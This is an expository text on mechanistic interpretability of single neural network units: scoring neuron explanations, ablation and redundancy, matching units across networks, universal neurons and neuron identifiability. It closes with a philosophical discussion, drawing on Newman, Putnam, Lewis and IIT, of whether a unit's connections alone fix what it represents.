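Researchers test a description's predictions by comparing two lists over the same inputs, one of the unit's activity and one of whether the description applies. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies all make this comparison, and differ mainly in the formula and in the source of the second list. That list can come from people judging each input, a labelled dataset, or a language model that reads the description and predicts the activity.

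A description is too narrow if it misses inputs that activate the unit (false negatives) and too broad if it covers inputs that don't (false positives). Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active only on pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the table, "overlap" is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do either.

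| Description | Share of active images that it covers | Share of covered images that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Perhaps the most common check is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only the first column, recall, so the broader description "animal" scores as well as "pet". It can also miss false negatives among weaker responses, such as the apparent loop detector's response to top-left strokes in the previous section.

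Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures in two ways. They took a correct description and either removed half of its labels at random, making it too narrow, or added labels where they didn't belong, making it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines the two middle columns of the table) and AUPRC, which does something similar over all possible thresholds for "active".

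Correlation also fails if the sample of inputs is badly chosen. To save computation, studies of language models often combine a unit's strongest inputs with a few random ones. For example, a unit might be active on 1% of tokens, while its description covers all of these plus another 4% on which the unit is inactive. Four out of five of the description's positive predictions would then be wrong. But a sample of the 50 strongest tokens and 50 random ones would contain only about two of these errors, so the correlation would be about 0.96, compared with 0.44 over the whole text. Oikarinen and colleagues say that the project in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's units sampled this way, so even the few explanations that scored well there may be too broad.

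A measure must pass both checks, but passing them doesn't make a high score conclusive. Investigators also have to score the description on inputs they didn't use to write it. Even then, accurate predictions of the unit's activity can't separate features that always occur together, like colour and ripeness in the apple example, or establish that later layers use that activity.

### Switching a unit off

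Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by ablating it, which means fixing the unit at zero or at its average value and running the network again. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit, but it may be far from anything the next layer normally receives from a sigmoid unit, whose values follow an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) got inconclusive results when they set units in sigmoid networks to zero, and clearer results when they used averages.

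A good reading of a unit lets us predict which answers will change when we alter the unit. For example, if we ablate the invented unit from the section on weights by holding its output at zero, the odds of 4 against 7 should fall sharply and the odds of 4 against 9 should barely change. For a unit in the last hidden layer, we can calculate these changes from its outgoing weights, so ablation adds little. Ablation is more informative for earlier units, because later layers can transform or cancel their contributions.

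#### Selective units and important units

The early ablation studies of image classifiers asked a coarser question: whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to accuracy than units that respond to many. The usual measure of class selectivity is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average activity for all other classes. For a ReLU unit it runs from 0 to 1.

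*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that selective and unselective units were about equally important in networks trained on MNIST and on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 networks, more selective units were less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428. This effect came almost entirely from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The units that are easiest to name therefore seemed no more useful than the rest.

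Later work qualified this conclusion, partly because total accuracy barely changes when a network gets worse at recognizing a single class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment on the image classifier AlexNet in which removing the ten most informative units for a class lowered the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. In another classifier, VGG-16, removing four of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer reduced detection of ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

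Amjad and colleagues found another problem in their own experiments, which included 50 digit-classification networks per training recipe, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. Units in the second layer generally carried more information about the digit than units in the first. When the researchers ranked both layers together and removed the units that varied least, they therefore removed almost the entire first layer, on which the rest of the network depended. In networks trained with dropout, removing 101 units in this order reduced accuracy by 51 percentage points more than removing 101 at random.

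Within a layer, the relationship reversed. Accuracy was 21.9 points higher after removing the 80 first-layer units with the least information about the digit than after removing 80 at random, and 47.4 points lower after removing the 80 with the most information. A relationship that reverses when groups are pooled is called Simpson's paradox. But Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, and a negative one in the first layer of a very small clothing classifier trained with dropout.

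*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also can't show whether a network needs selective units, because it only damages a network that has already learned to rely on the units it has. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by adding a term to the training loss that controls how selective the units become. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and learning it sometimes impaired them. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs.

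These findings concern selectivity for classes, which is only one kind of meaning. A perfect loop detector would have modest class selectivity because it would respond to 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a study in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. The finding that class-selective units matter little is therefore a weak argument against interpreting units as detectors of smaller features.

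### Units that cover for each other

A unit can have exactly the role in its description and still appear useless under ablation, because another unit does the same job. Suppose a simplified digit network chooses between 3 and 8, and the score for 3 is 2. Two identical loop detectors, a and b, have the value 1 whenever there is a loop, and each then adds 3 to the score for 8.

The effect is even harder to see if b sits one layer after a and has the value ReLU(1 − a) on images with loops, so that b is off while a is on. Each unit now adds 6 to the score for 8 when it is active, and a's contribution passes through another unit first. The table shows the score and probability of 8 for an image with a loop.

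| Units removed | Identical copies | One unit backs up the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (98%) | 6 (98%) |
| a | 3 (73%) | 6 (98%) |
| b | 3 (73%) | 6 (98%) |
| a and b | 0 (12%) | 0 (12%) |

With identical copies, removing either unit lowers the score by 3 but leaves the answer at 8, so accuracy doesn't change. An investigator who records scores instead of accuracy would see the effect. With a backup, the score stays the same too, so the investigator would have to notice that b switches on when a is removed, or hold b at its normal value of zero while removing a.

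Units compensate for one another often enough to matter when testing them by removal. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Meyes and colleagues on a digit network with two hidden layers, in which removing two units together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined. In Amjad and colleagues' own networks, removing the 50 lowest-ranked units from a 100-unit second layer caused almost no loss in performance. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Removing units cumulatively in a fixed order detects redundancy with fewer tests, but it doesn't identify which units compensate for which.

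A unit's role can also depend on another unit. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, the class is 1 if exactly one of two on-off units is on. If all four combinations are equally common, either unit alone carries no information about the class. Fixing either unit at zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and fixing both lowers it no further. Ablation would show that each unit is essential, but one could not describe either unit's role without mentioning the other.

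### Matching units between networks

Testing whether a role is repeatable requires finding its counterpart in another network, where the order of the units is arbitrary. The usual approach gives a similarity score Sᵢⱼ to every unit i in network A and unit j in network B, then looks for the pairing π with the highest total:

maximise S₁,π₍₁₎ + S₂,π₍₂₎ + … + Sₙ,π₍ₙ₎

This is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in roughly n³ steps, without trying all n! pairings. Lässig's matching of output units was harder to compute because he compared relations within each network and so had no separate score for each pair of units.

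Two units per network are enough to show how the choice of method matters.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.5, so the assignment method separates A1 and B1, the two most similar units. A stricter method accepts a pair only if each unit is the other's closest match. It pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched. The assignment method suits merging whole networks, where every unit needs a partner. The stricter method is safer for deciding whether a particular role recurs, because it can find that a unit has no counterpart.

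The similarity scores can come from activity or from weights. Activity matching runs both networks on the same inputs and correlates the units' values. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses it to combine similar layers of a transformer. Weight matching needs no data. For networks with one hidden layer, *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and matches the units whose lists are closest. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes this distance but not the correlation of its activity, so units should be put on a standard scale before their weights are compared. In deeper networks, the order of the units in one layer also affects the order of the next layer's incoming weights. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a common method that handles this by matching one layer at a time.

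Matching algorithms can recover the correct pairing of units when one exists. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026), weight matching recovered every correspondence between a network and a shuffled copy of itself, for three kinds of network. A shuffled copy has the same units by construction, so this result does not show whether separate training runs learn the same units.

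One test is to merge independently trained networks by averaging their weights. If two networks contain a loop detector and a stroke detector in opposite orders, averaging mixes the two roles in both units. *Model Merging* reports that once the units are aligned, the average often performs about as well as the originals. Success is evidence that the layers as wholes have much in common, but it does not show that any particular unit has a close counterpart. Failure is also ambiguous, because mismatched activity levels can make the average perform poorly even when the alignment is good.

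### How many units recur

The most direct counts of units that recur across training runs come from language models that differ only in their random initialization. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five such copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. For each unit in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any unit in another copy and subtracted its highest correlation with any of a set of random mixtures of the other copy's units. They averaged this difference over the other four copies and called the unit universal if the average exceeded 0.5.

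Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in the medium-sized model, or about 1.3%, were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Most universal units had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and one to medical text. Another lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Universal units also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of units with a single role.

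The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, counted universal units at three stages of the small model's training. At the last stage, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. Over 80% of universal units remained universal from one stage to the next.

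Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the universal units changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. If that is right, a language model could lose about 94% of its hidden units with little effect on its output. Such a remarkable result needs independent confirmation, especially because the study used only 5 million tokens and small models.

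Similar units can also appear in quite different models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched an image generator and several image classifiers for units that were among each other's five closest matches. It found shared units for edges, faces and other things. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They counted two units as a match only if each was the other's closest.

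The number of matches grew with the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units, a factor of 50, so the largest would have roughly 7 to 15 times as many matches as the smallest. The share of its units with a match would be between 14% and 31% of the smallest model's share. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend. As models grew, the recurring units became more selective, while the rest stayed mixed.

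Dravid and colleagues suggest that features compete for units. On their account, the most useful features get units largely to themselves and recur across networks, while many more features share units in combinations that differ between networks. A larger model can give more features their own units, but it also represents many more features that have to share. This account fits the evidence on superposition, but it assumes a particular distribution of features' importance, which nobody has measured directly.

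*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently small networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and their adjacent layers are similar up to a linear transformation, then their individual units must also match. Trained networks usually have many spare units, so they may not be small enough for the theorem to apply, and the low counts in GPT-2 don't contradict it.

### Building in which unit learns what

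Even a feature learned in every training run normally appears in a different unit each time. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, asked when a network's design can make the feature appear in the same numbered unit in every run. They call this property neuron identifiability. It is narrower than the identifiability of weights from a function, and they assume that different runs learn roughly the same features.

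Ordinary hidden units are interchangeable, so the design has to make them different. Bürgin and colleagues study layers whose weights have the form

F + D ⊙ W

where training changes only W, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. F and D are fixed before training and are the same in every run. In one version, D is 0 for a random selection of each unit's incoming weights and 1 for the rest. The selected weights stay frozen at the values in F, which may be random numbers or zero. Lim and colleagues had proved in 2024 that if every unit has a different selection of frozen weights, reordering the units is no longer a symmetry.

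#### Why different wiring may not be enough

That proof covers all possible inputs, but training uses only the inputs in the data. Bürgin and colleagues therefore ask how large a unit's trainable weights must be to compute a given feature on those inputs. They define the cost of the feature for that unit as the smallest possible length of the trainable weights. Training tends to favour small weights, so a feature should end up in a unit where its cost is low. The swap cost of two units is the increase in total squared cost when they exchange features.

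A small example of theirs has four inputs and two units. The inputs carry two independent quantities, u and v, in the form

(u, εu, v, εv)

where ε is between 0 and 1. Unit 1 receives only the first and last inputs, and unit 2 receives only the middle two. All their frozen weights are zero. To compute ReLU(u), unit 1 needs a weight of 1 on the first input, while unit 2 needs a weight of 1/ε on the second. For ReLU(v) it is the other way round.

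| ε | Squared cost with u in unit 1, v in unit 2 | Squared cost with v in unit 1, u in unit 2 | Swap cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 | 198 |
| 0 | 2 | impossible | infinite |

When ε is 1, both quantities reach both units at full strength, so the units can swap features without any loss of performance on the data, even though their different wiring breaks the symmetry in the weights. Images are similar, since a unit that isn't connected to one pixel can usually get nearly the same information from neighbouring pixels.

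Bürgin and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. They copied two random numbers into the inputs, varying how many inputs held each number, and trained pairs of networks on these inputs with all frozen weights set to zero. They could average two networks directly, without matching the units first, when each number appeared in only one input, but the average performed badly when each appeared in many.

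#### What frozen weights add

Nonzero frozen weights bias each unit toward particular features. For example, a layer with two units that each receive a single number x might have to compute ReLU(2x) and ReLU(−2x), where each weight is the sum of a frozen part and a trained part. If the frozen parts are 3 and −3, training can produce ReLU(2x) in the first unit and ReLU(−2x) in the second by adding −1 and +1, for a squared penalty of 2. Swapping the features would require adding −5 and +5, for a squared penalty of 50. If both frozen parts were zero, the penalty would be 8 either way.

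When the frozen parts are much larger than the trained ones, the swap cost is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the frozen parts, counting only differences that the data can reveal. With many units and simple data, some frozen parts are bound to lie close together. Bürgin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the smallest distance among m units when the data vary in k dimensions. It is proportional to

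√k · m^(−2/k)

For 64 units, the second factor is 0.016 when k is 2, 0.35 when k is 8 and 0.77 when k is 32. In networks of this width, averaging two independently trained copies without matching lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when k was 2, 15.7 when k was 8 and 6.1 when k was 32. These drops agree with the prediction, though each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

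On MNIST, Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 512 units per hidden layer and froze 64 of each hidden unit's incoming weights. When the frozen weights were zero, averaging the networks without first matching their units failed, as it did for ordinary networks. It succeeded when the frozen weights were random and large enough. Pairing the units by number then gave nearly as high a total correlation as the best possible pairing, while random pairings scored much lower. The effect was weaker in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In a vision transformer, random frozen weights noticeably improved the averaged network, but its accuracy stayed well below that of the originals.

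A drawback of the method is that large frozen weights keep the units close to the random features they began with, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that such networks can't approximate certain functions well. Very large frozen weights also made the transformer harder to train.

An interpreter would benefit if unit 37 kept its description when someone retrained the network with the same frozen weights. But the network's design is partly responsible for this repeatability. If unit 37 detects loops in every run, the frozen weights may be why the feature appears in that unit, and perhaps why it appears at all. Drawing new frozen weights and looking for a loop detector anywhere in the layer would help show whether the task or the design favours the feature.

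### Verdicts by test

A test can support "recoverable" only by confirming a description that came from the weights.

| Result | Single? | Recoverable? | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the strongest examples | No, other responses may be weaker | No | No |
| The description predicts activity over the whole range | Yes, if it names one property | Yes, if it came from the weights | No |
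| Removing or setting the unit has the predicted effect | No, the unit may have other uses | Yes, for the unit's effect, if the prediction came from the weights | No |
| Removing the unit has no effect | No verdict | No verdict until likely backups are removed too | No |
| Independent runs contain a unit with closely matching activity | Indirect support, since recurring units tend to be more selective | No | Yes |
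| Averaging two networks works after matching | No | No | Weak support, for the layer as a whole |
| The same numbered unit has the same role in runs that share frozen weights | No | No | Yes, but only for that design |

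## Whether connections alone can fix what a unit is about

Every test in the previous section relies on something outside the network, such as sorted images, labels or a second network. Lässig wanted to know whether a unit could be about something through its connections alone. Philosophers have debated similar claims since the 1920s, and their objections help show what connections can and cannot settle.

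### The argument from bit strings

Lässig starts from the contrast between computer files and brain states. The same bit string can be a JPEG picture to one program and an MP3 sound to another, but the brain state of someone who sees a red square cannot equally well be the experience of a green triangle. From his paper and the essay that preceded it, one can reconstruct this argument:

1. A conscious brain state has one definite content.
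2. That content depends only on what is inside the brain.
3. A code has a definite content only if something decodes it or if the code itself determines how to read it.
4. A decoder inside the brain would only turn one code into another, and the same question would arise about the new code.
5. A conscious brain state must therefore determine its own reading.
6. Relations among the parts of a state can determine how to read it.
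7. A part's place in a web of relations can therefore settle what the part is about.

The second premise is narrow representationalism, which Lässig takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. On this view, two brains that are identical molecule for molecule represent the same things, whatever their surroundings. The sixth premise comes from structuralism, the view that an experience is what it is because of its relations to other experiences. For example, blue is more similar to purple than to orange.

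The first two premises are about conscious brains, and Lässig does not claim that digit networks are conscious. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a hidden unit to have a definite content. His experiments bear only on the sixth premise. They support it to the extent that similarities between weights distinguished ten output units. The decoder did much worse when Lässig gave it only the target unit's similarities to the other nine and hid the similarities among those nine, so the whole pattern of similarities matters.

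### How much relations narrow things down

Lässig illustrates the sixth premise with a picture of a square on a five-by-five grid. If its 25 pixel values are given only as a list, they could be placed in the grid in 25! ways, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵. He then adds the 40 relations that link neighbouring values. Only eight arrangements preserve all of them: the original, three rotations and four mirror images.

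A relabelling that leaves every relation in place is called an automorphism. A centred square looks the same in all eight rotated and reflected arrangements of the pixels, but a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. In the revised paper, Lässig's pixel decoder avoided this problem by predicting only a pixel's distance from the centre of the image, which is the same in all eight arrangements.

Exact automorphisms are unlikely in a trained network, because no two measured similarities are quite equal. A harder problem is deciding which relations count. Output units can be compared by cosine similarity, but also by the distances between their weight vectors or by the vectors' lengths. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) treats incompatible structures and arbitrary redefinitions as problems for structural accounts of experience. To solve them, it requires a proposed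 structure to have a counterpart in the experience itself. We cannot check a relation against a digit network's experience, so the choice of relation needs some other justification.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, not its qualities. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

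Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. A map with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other has the same structure, although dots are nothing like people. But for any given structure, any collection with the right number of things has some relation with that structure. So saying only that such a relation exists tells us no more than how many things there are.

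This affects the three unlabelled output units in the earlier matching example, which were identified by assuming that similar weights correspond to shared strokes. The order of the similarities would fit just as well if similar weights corresponded to closeness in counting.

| Pair of units | Similarity | Reading by shared strokes | Reading by closeness in counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.55 | 9 and 4 | 7 and 9, which differ by 2 |
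| A and B | 0.25 | 7 and 9 | 4 and 7, which differ by 3 |
| A and C | −0.05 | 7 and 4 | 4 and 9, which differ by 5 |

Unit B stands for 9 on one reading and 7 on the other. We prefer the first because we know the network learned from images, not arithmetic, but the three similarities don't include that information.

Newman considered restricting which relations count, for example by excluding "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between certain listed things. He imagined four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds only between *a* and each of the other three. This relation seems fictitious, but the real relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects the same events. A defender could then admit only "important" relations. Newman answered that nobody can compare the importance of relations when all they know about each is which things it connects.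 He concluded that Russell needed direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity between events.

Someone studying a network is in a better position than Russell because they can specify the relation between the units exactly, for example as cosine similarity. But they must also say which relation among the things represented is supposed to match it, and this is the difficult part.

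Having more units makes it easier to rule out interpretations if only fairly simple relations are considered. Closeness in counting puts the ten digits on a line, and the 45 pairwise similarities learned from images are unlikely to fit a line as well as they fit shared strokes. This supports Lässig's claim that richer structures leave fewer interpretations, but only if relations are restricted in this way. Newman also asked for evidence that restricting the relations excludes any structures at all. Lässig's finding that digit and clothing networks have distinguishable patterns is a little evidence that it does, but it covers only two candidates.

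### Putnam's cats and cherries

In *Reason, truth and history*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1981) imagined an ant whose trail happens to look like Winston Churchill. He argued that the trail is not in itself a picture of Churchill, because similarity is not enough for representation. Similarity is not necessary either, since the printed name refers to Churchill without resembling him.

His permutation argument goes further. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, gives the simplest version. Take a permutation π that exchanges the objects in the world, and let "cat" apply to whatever π puts in the place of cats, which might be cherries. To keep every sentence's truth value the same, replace each relation R with a relation R* such that

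R*(π(x), π(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) holds

Suppose we reinterpret a language by replacing each object its words refer to with another object, and by reading "on" as "on*", a relation that holds between two replacements exactly when the first original object is on the second. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry replaces the cat, then the cherry is on* whatever replaces the mat. The same sentences are true under both interpretations, so they cannot determine which interpretation is right.

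If π swaps 3 and 8 in the digit network, the unit we took to stand for 3s now stands for 8s, and "shares strokes with" becomes a new relation that treats each 8 as if it were a 3. All 45 similarities fit this interpretation as well as they fit the original. A more distinctive pattern would rule out automorphisms, which keep the relation fixed, but it would not help here because the relation changes along with the labels.

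Putnam meant the argument to discredit metaphysical realism, according to which even an ideal theory of the world could be false. He did not believe that reference is this indeterminate. David Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) credited Newman with anticipating the argument. Lewis used it to reject a different assumption, that the only limit on what our words refer to is that our theory must come out true.

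Lewis proposed that some things and classes are more natural than others, and that the more natural they are, the more eligible they are for words to refer to. The best interpretation makes the theory as true as possible while assigning referents that are as natural as possible. The exchanged relation is less eligible than shared strokes because its definition has to mention the exchange. Eligibility helps less clearly with the three units in the table, since closeness in counting is also a natural relation. Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain.

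Putnam objected that any such restriction is just more theory, whose words can also be reinterpreted. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to conform to the restriction itself, not merely make a sentence about it true. This difference matters for networks because adding another hidden layer only gives an interpreter more relations to satisfy, and a permuted interpretation can satisfy those too. A camera that sends pixel values to the input units restricts interpretation more, because its effect on the network doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the units.

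### Swapping the labels 3 and 8

Suppose a programmer trains the digit network twice on the same images in the same order. For the second run, the programmer labels every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, and swaps the starting weights and biases of output units 3 and 8. All other random choices are the same. From the start of training to the end, the two networks then differ only in the order of these two output units.

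Once someone shuffles the output units, no one can tell the two networks apart by their wiring. Matching against five conventionally labelled networks would give the name "3" to the unit that responds to images of 3s in both. Without matching errors, all ten names would agree with the programmer's labels in the first run, but only eight would agree in the second. If the reference networks had the swapped labels, eight would agree in the first run and all ten in the second. A unit's position in the pattern of connections therefore corresponds to the kind of image it responds to, while its name comes from the reference networks.

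The connections don't fully determine even what kind of image a unit is about. If the programmer had scrambled the 784 pixels of every image in the same way and reordered the starting weights to match, training would have produced the same network with its input units reordered. An investigator who didn't know the order would see that some inputs belong together, but not that they form the shape of a 3.

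Neighbouring pixels have similar outgoing weights, so the investigator could rebuild much of the grid, though perhaps upside down. The unit for 6s would then seem to respond to 9s, and the unit for 9s to 6s. The unit for 4s would seem to respond to a shape that is not a digit, which would expose the mistake to anyone who knows, from a source outside the network, what digits look like.

A hidden loop detector has no label to swap, so its role does not depend on the digits' names. In both runs, it responds to the same images and raises the score of the output unit for images of 8s, whatever that unit is called. However, calling it a *loop* detector still depends on knowing how the pixels are arranged.

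### Do decoders discover or impose structure?

Lässig anticipated the objection that his methods are themselves external decoders, which he wanted to do without. He replies in his paper that JPEG is an arbitrary convention, whereas his methods discover structure already in the network. As evidence, he points out that they generalise across architectures. He used three designs (two hidden layers of 50 units, two of 25, and one of 100) as both reference and test, and matching worked well in all nine combinations. In a footnote to his earlier essay, he also says that using a decoder to find out whether a representation is unambiguous does not mean that the representation needs that decoder.

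This is a good reply about the pattern. The JPEG format is a convention that people could have designed differently, whereas 4s and 9s share strokes regardless of any convention. If the methods imposed structure on whatever they were given, they should also have worked on untrained networks, but their accuracy there was near chance.

The reply does not extend to the labels. Lässig writes that someone with enough pairs of bit strings and pictures could work out the JPEG code too. He denies that this gives a single bit string a meaning of its own, because a conscious state has definite content at one moment, without an observer comparing it with other states. Five labelled reference networks serve the same purpose as those pairs, so by his own standard, successful matching does not establish that a network's content is intrinsic to it.

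The same standard creates a difficulty for weights. Lässig holds that only relations present at the moment can determine an experience, but a network's weights are the same whichever image it is processing. He acknowledges that connections represent only possible interactions and suggests that correlations between units' activity might serve better. But estimating a correlation usually takes many inputs, so this may not solve the problem.

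One could avoid labelled networks by measuring how much the images of each pair of digits overlap, then matching a new network's output similarities to those measurements. This would directly test whether the wiring mirrors a relation among the things it is supposed to represent. It would still rely on labelled images, and on the choice to compare digits by how much their images overlap rather than by how close they are in counting order.

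### Use, causes and training

On other accounts, a unit's content depends on more than the relations among a network's units. These accounts disagree about whether a hidden unit that responds to loops and raises the score for 8 would keep the same content in three altered situations. In the first, the same weights arise by chance, without training. In the second, the input units receive signals from 784 microphones instead of a camera. In the third, someone changes the unit's outgoing weights so that later layers use it for something else.

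| What determines content | Weights arise by chance | Microphones replace the camera | Outgoing weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations inside the network | Same | Same | Different |
| Use in the wider system | Same | Different | Different |
| What now causes the activity | Same | Different | Same |
| What training shaped the unit to do | No content | Same, but the unit now makes errors | Same, until further training |

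Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, defend a version of the second account. They are structuralists about experience but think that a structure has content only through the way a system uses it. In their main example, one group of brain cells represents colour on two axes, red–green and blue–yellow, and another represents emotion on two axes, negative–positive and calm–aroused. The two spaces can have exactly the same structure, and they could swap roles if they were connected differently, so what each axis stands for must depend on what comes before and after it in the system.

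They also require later processes to use the relations within the structure. A brain area might represent similar colours with overlapping activity patterns, but if the next stage passes on only the strongest signal, it treats orange as no closer to red than to blue. Researchers could still measure the similarities, but the brain would not be using them.

Similarly, when a program picks the largest of the digit network's ten outputs, the result is the same whether 9 was a close second to 4 or far behind. Nothing in the network compares the output units' rows of weights, either. By Paßler and Doerig's standard, the similarities Lässig measured are therefore poor candidates for what gives the output units their content.

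Hidden units suit this account better because later layers use their values. The account implies that two units with identical incoming weights can differ in content if later layers use them differently. Paßler and Doerig borrow an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a firefly's flash signals a mate to other fireflies and prey to a predator. An investigator would then have to include the outgoing weights in any statement of what a unit represents. But if the context stops at the edge of the network, Putnam's permutation argument applies to the network as a whole. Paßler and Doerig include stimuli and behaviour in the context, which helps to fix the content but gives up the claim that internal relations are enough.

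On a simple causal theory, a unit is about whatever normally activates it. The output unit for images of 3s is then about 3s, whatever label the programmer gave it. But the theory has to explain error, since a badly written 1 can activate the unit for 7. It must also specify which cause the unit is about, because the ink on the paper, the light reaching the camera and the pixel values all contribute to a hidden unit's activity. Lewis thought that causal theories of reference often work, but not always. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception, so appealing to causes may not be enough to escape it.

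Teleological theories explain error through function. They hold that a unit is about what selection or training shaped it to detect. This works well for output units, because the training labels set a standard. Training also shaped the hidden loop detector, but only by lowering the network's error. If closed loops and a certain roundness always occurred together in the training images, detecting either would have lowered the error equally, so the unit's history may not determine which one it is about. A unit that never helped to lower the error would have no function.

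### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, differs from Lässig's proposal but also places meaning inside the system. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) argue in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* that the meaning of an experience is how it feels, and that both correspond to a structure of causes and effects among the system's own units. In their view, a stimulus only triggers this meaning, and a dream can have it without one. Evolution, development and learning explain why the structure usually fits the environment.

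Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, give examples of how the pattern of connections could determine the kind of content. They propose that a grid with connections in both directions accounts for the feeling of space. In such a grid, a group of units has its causes and effects among the same units. They link the feeling of time passing to a one-way chain, where the causes and effects lie in different places.

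*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) suggests that IIT can answer Newman's objection by grounding the relations between experiences in the structure of each experience. The theory specifies a definite relation, cause and effect, as Newman required. But it explains what an experience is like for the system that has it, not which things in the world the experience is about.

Mayner and colleagues measure the link with the world separately, by how strongly a stimulus triggers a state:

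t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli. The formula applies when p is at least q; otherwise t is zero. If a state occurs for a quarter of all stimuli on average and for half of the presentations of one stimulus, t is 0.5 for that stimulus. A trained digit network responds the same way every time it is given the same image, so if we count an output unit as either on or off, every image that turns it on has p = 1 and t = 1. A badly written 1 that turns on the unit for 7 triggers it as fully as a real 7 does, so this measure cannot identify errors.

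The theory also requires that every way of dividing a system reduce its power to affect and be affected. The digit network seems to fail this test because no connections run from later layers back to earlier ones, so cutting the network in that direction removes nothing. Its hidden units would then have no intrinsic meaning, however reliably they respond to loops.

Paßler and Doerig object that IIT ties experience to connections that may not affect what the system is currently doing. Removing a connection from an inactive cell changes the structure of possible causes and effects but not the current processing. Similarly, if a ReLU unit is off for a given image, cutting its outgoing connections doesn't change the network's answer for that image, though it may change the answers for others.
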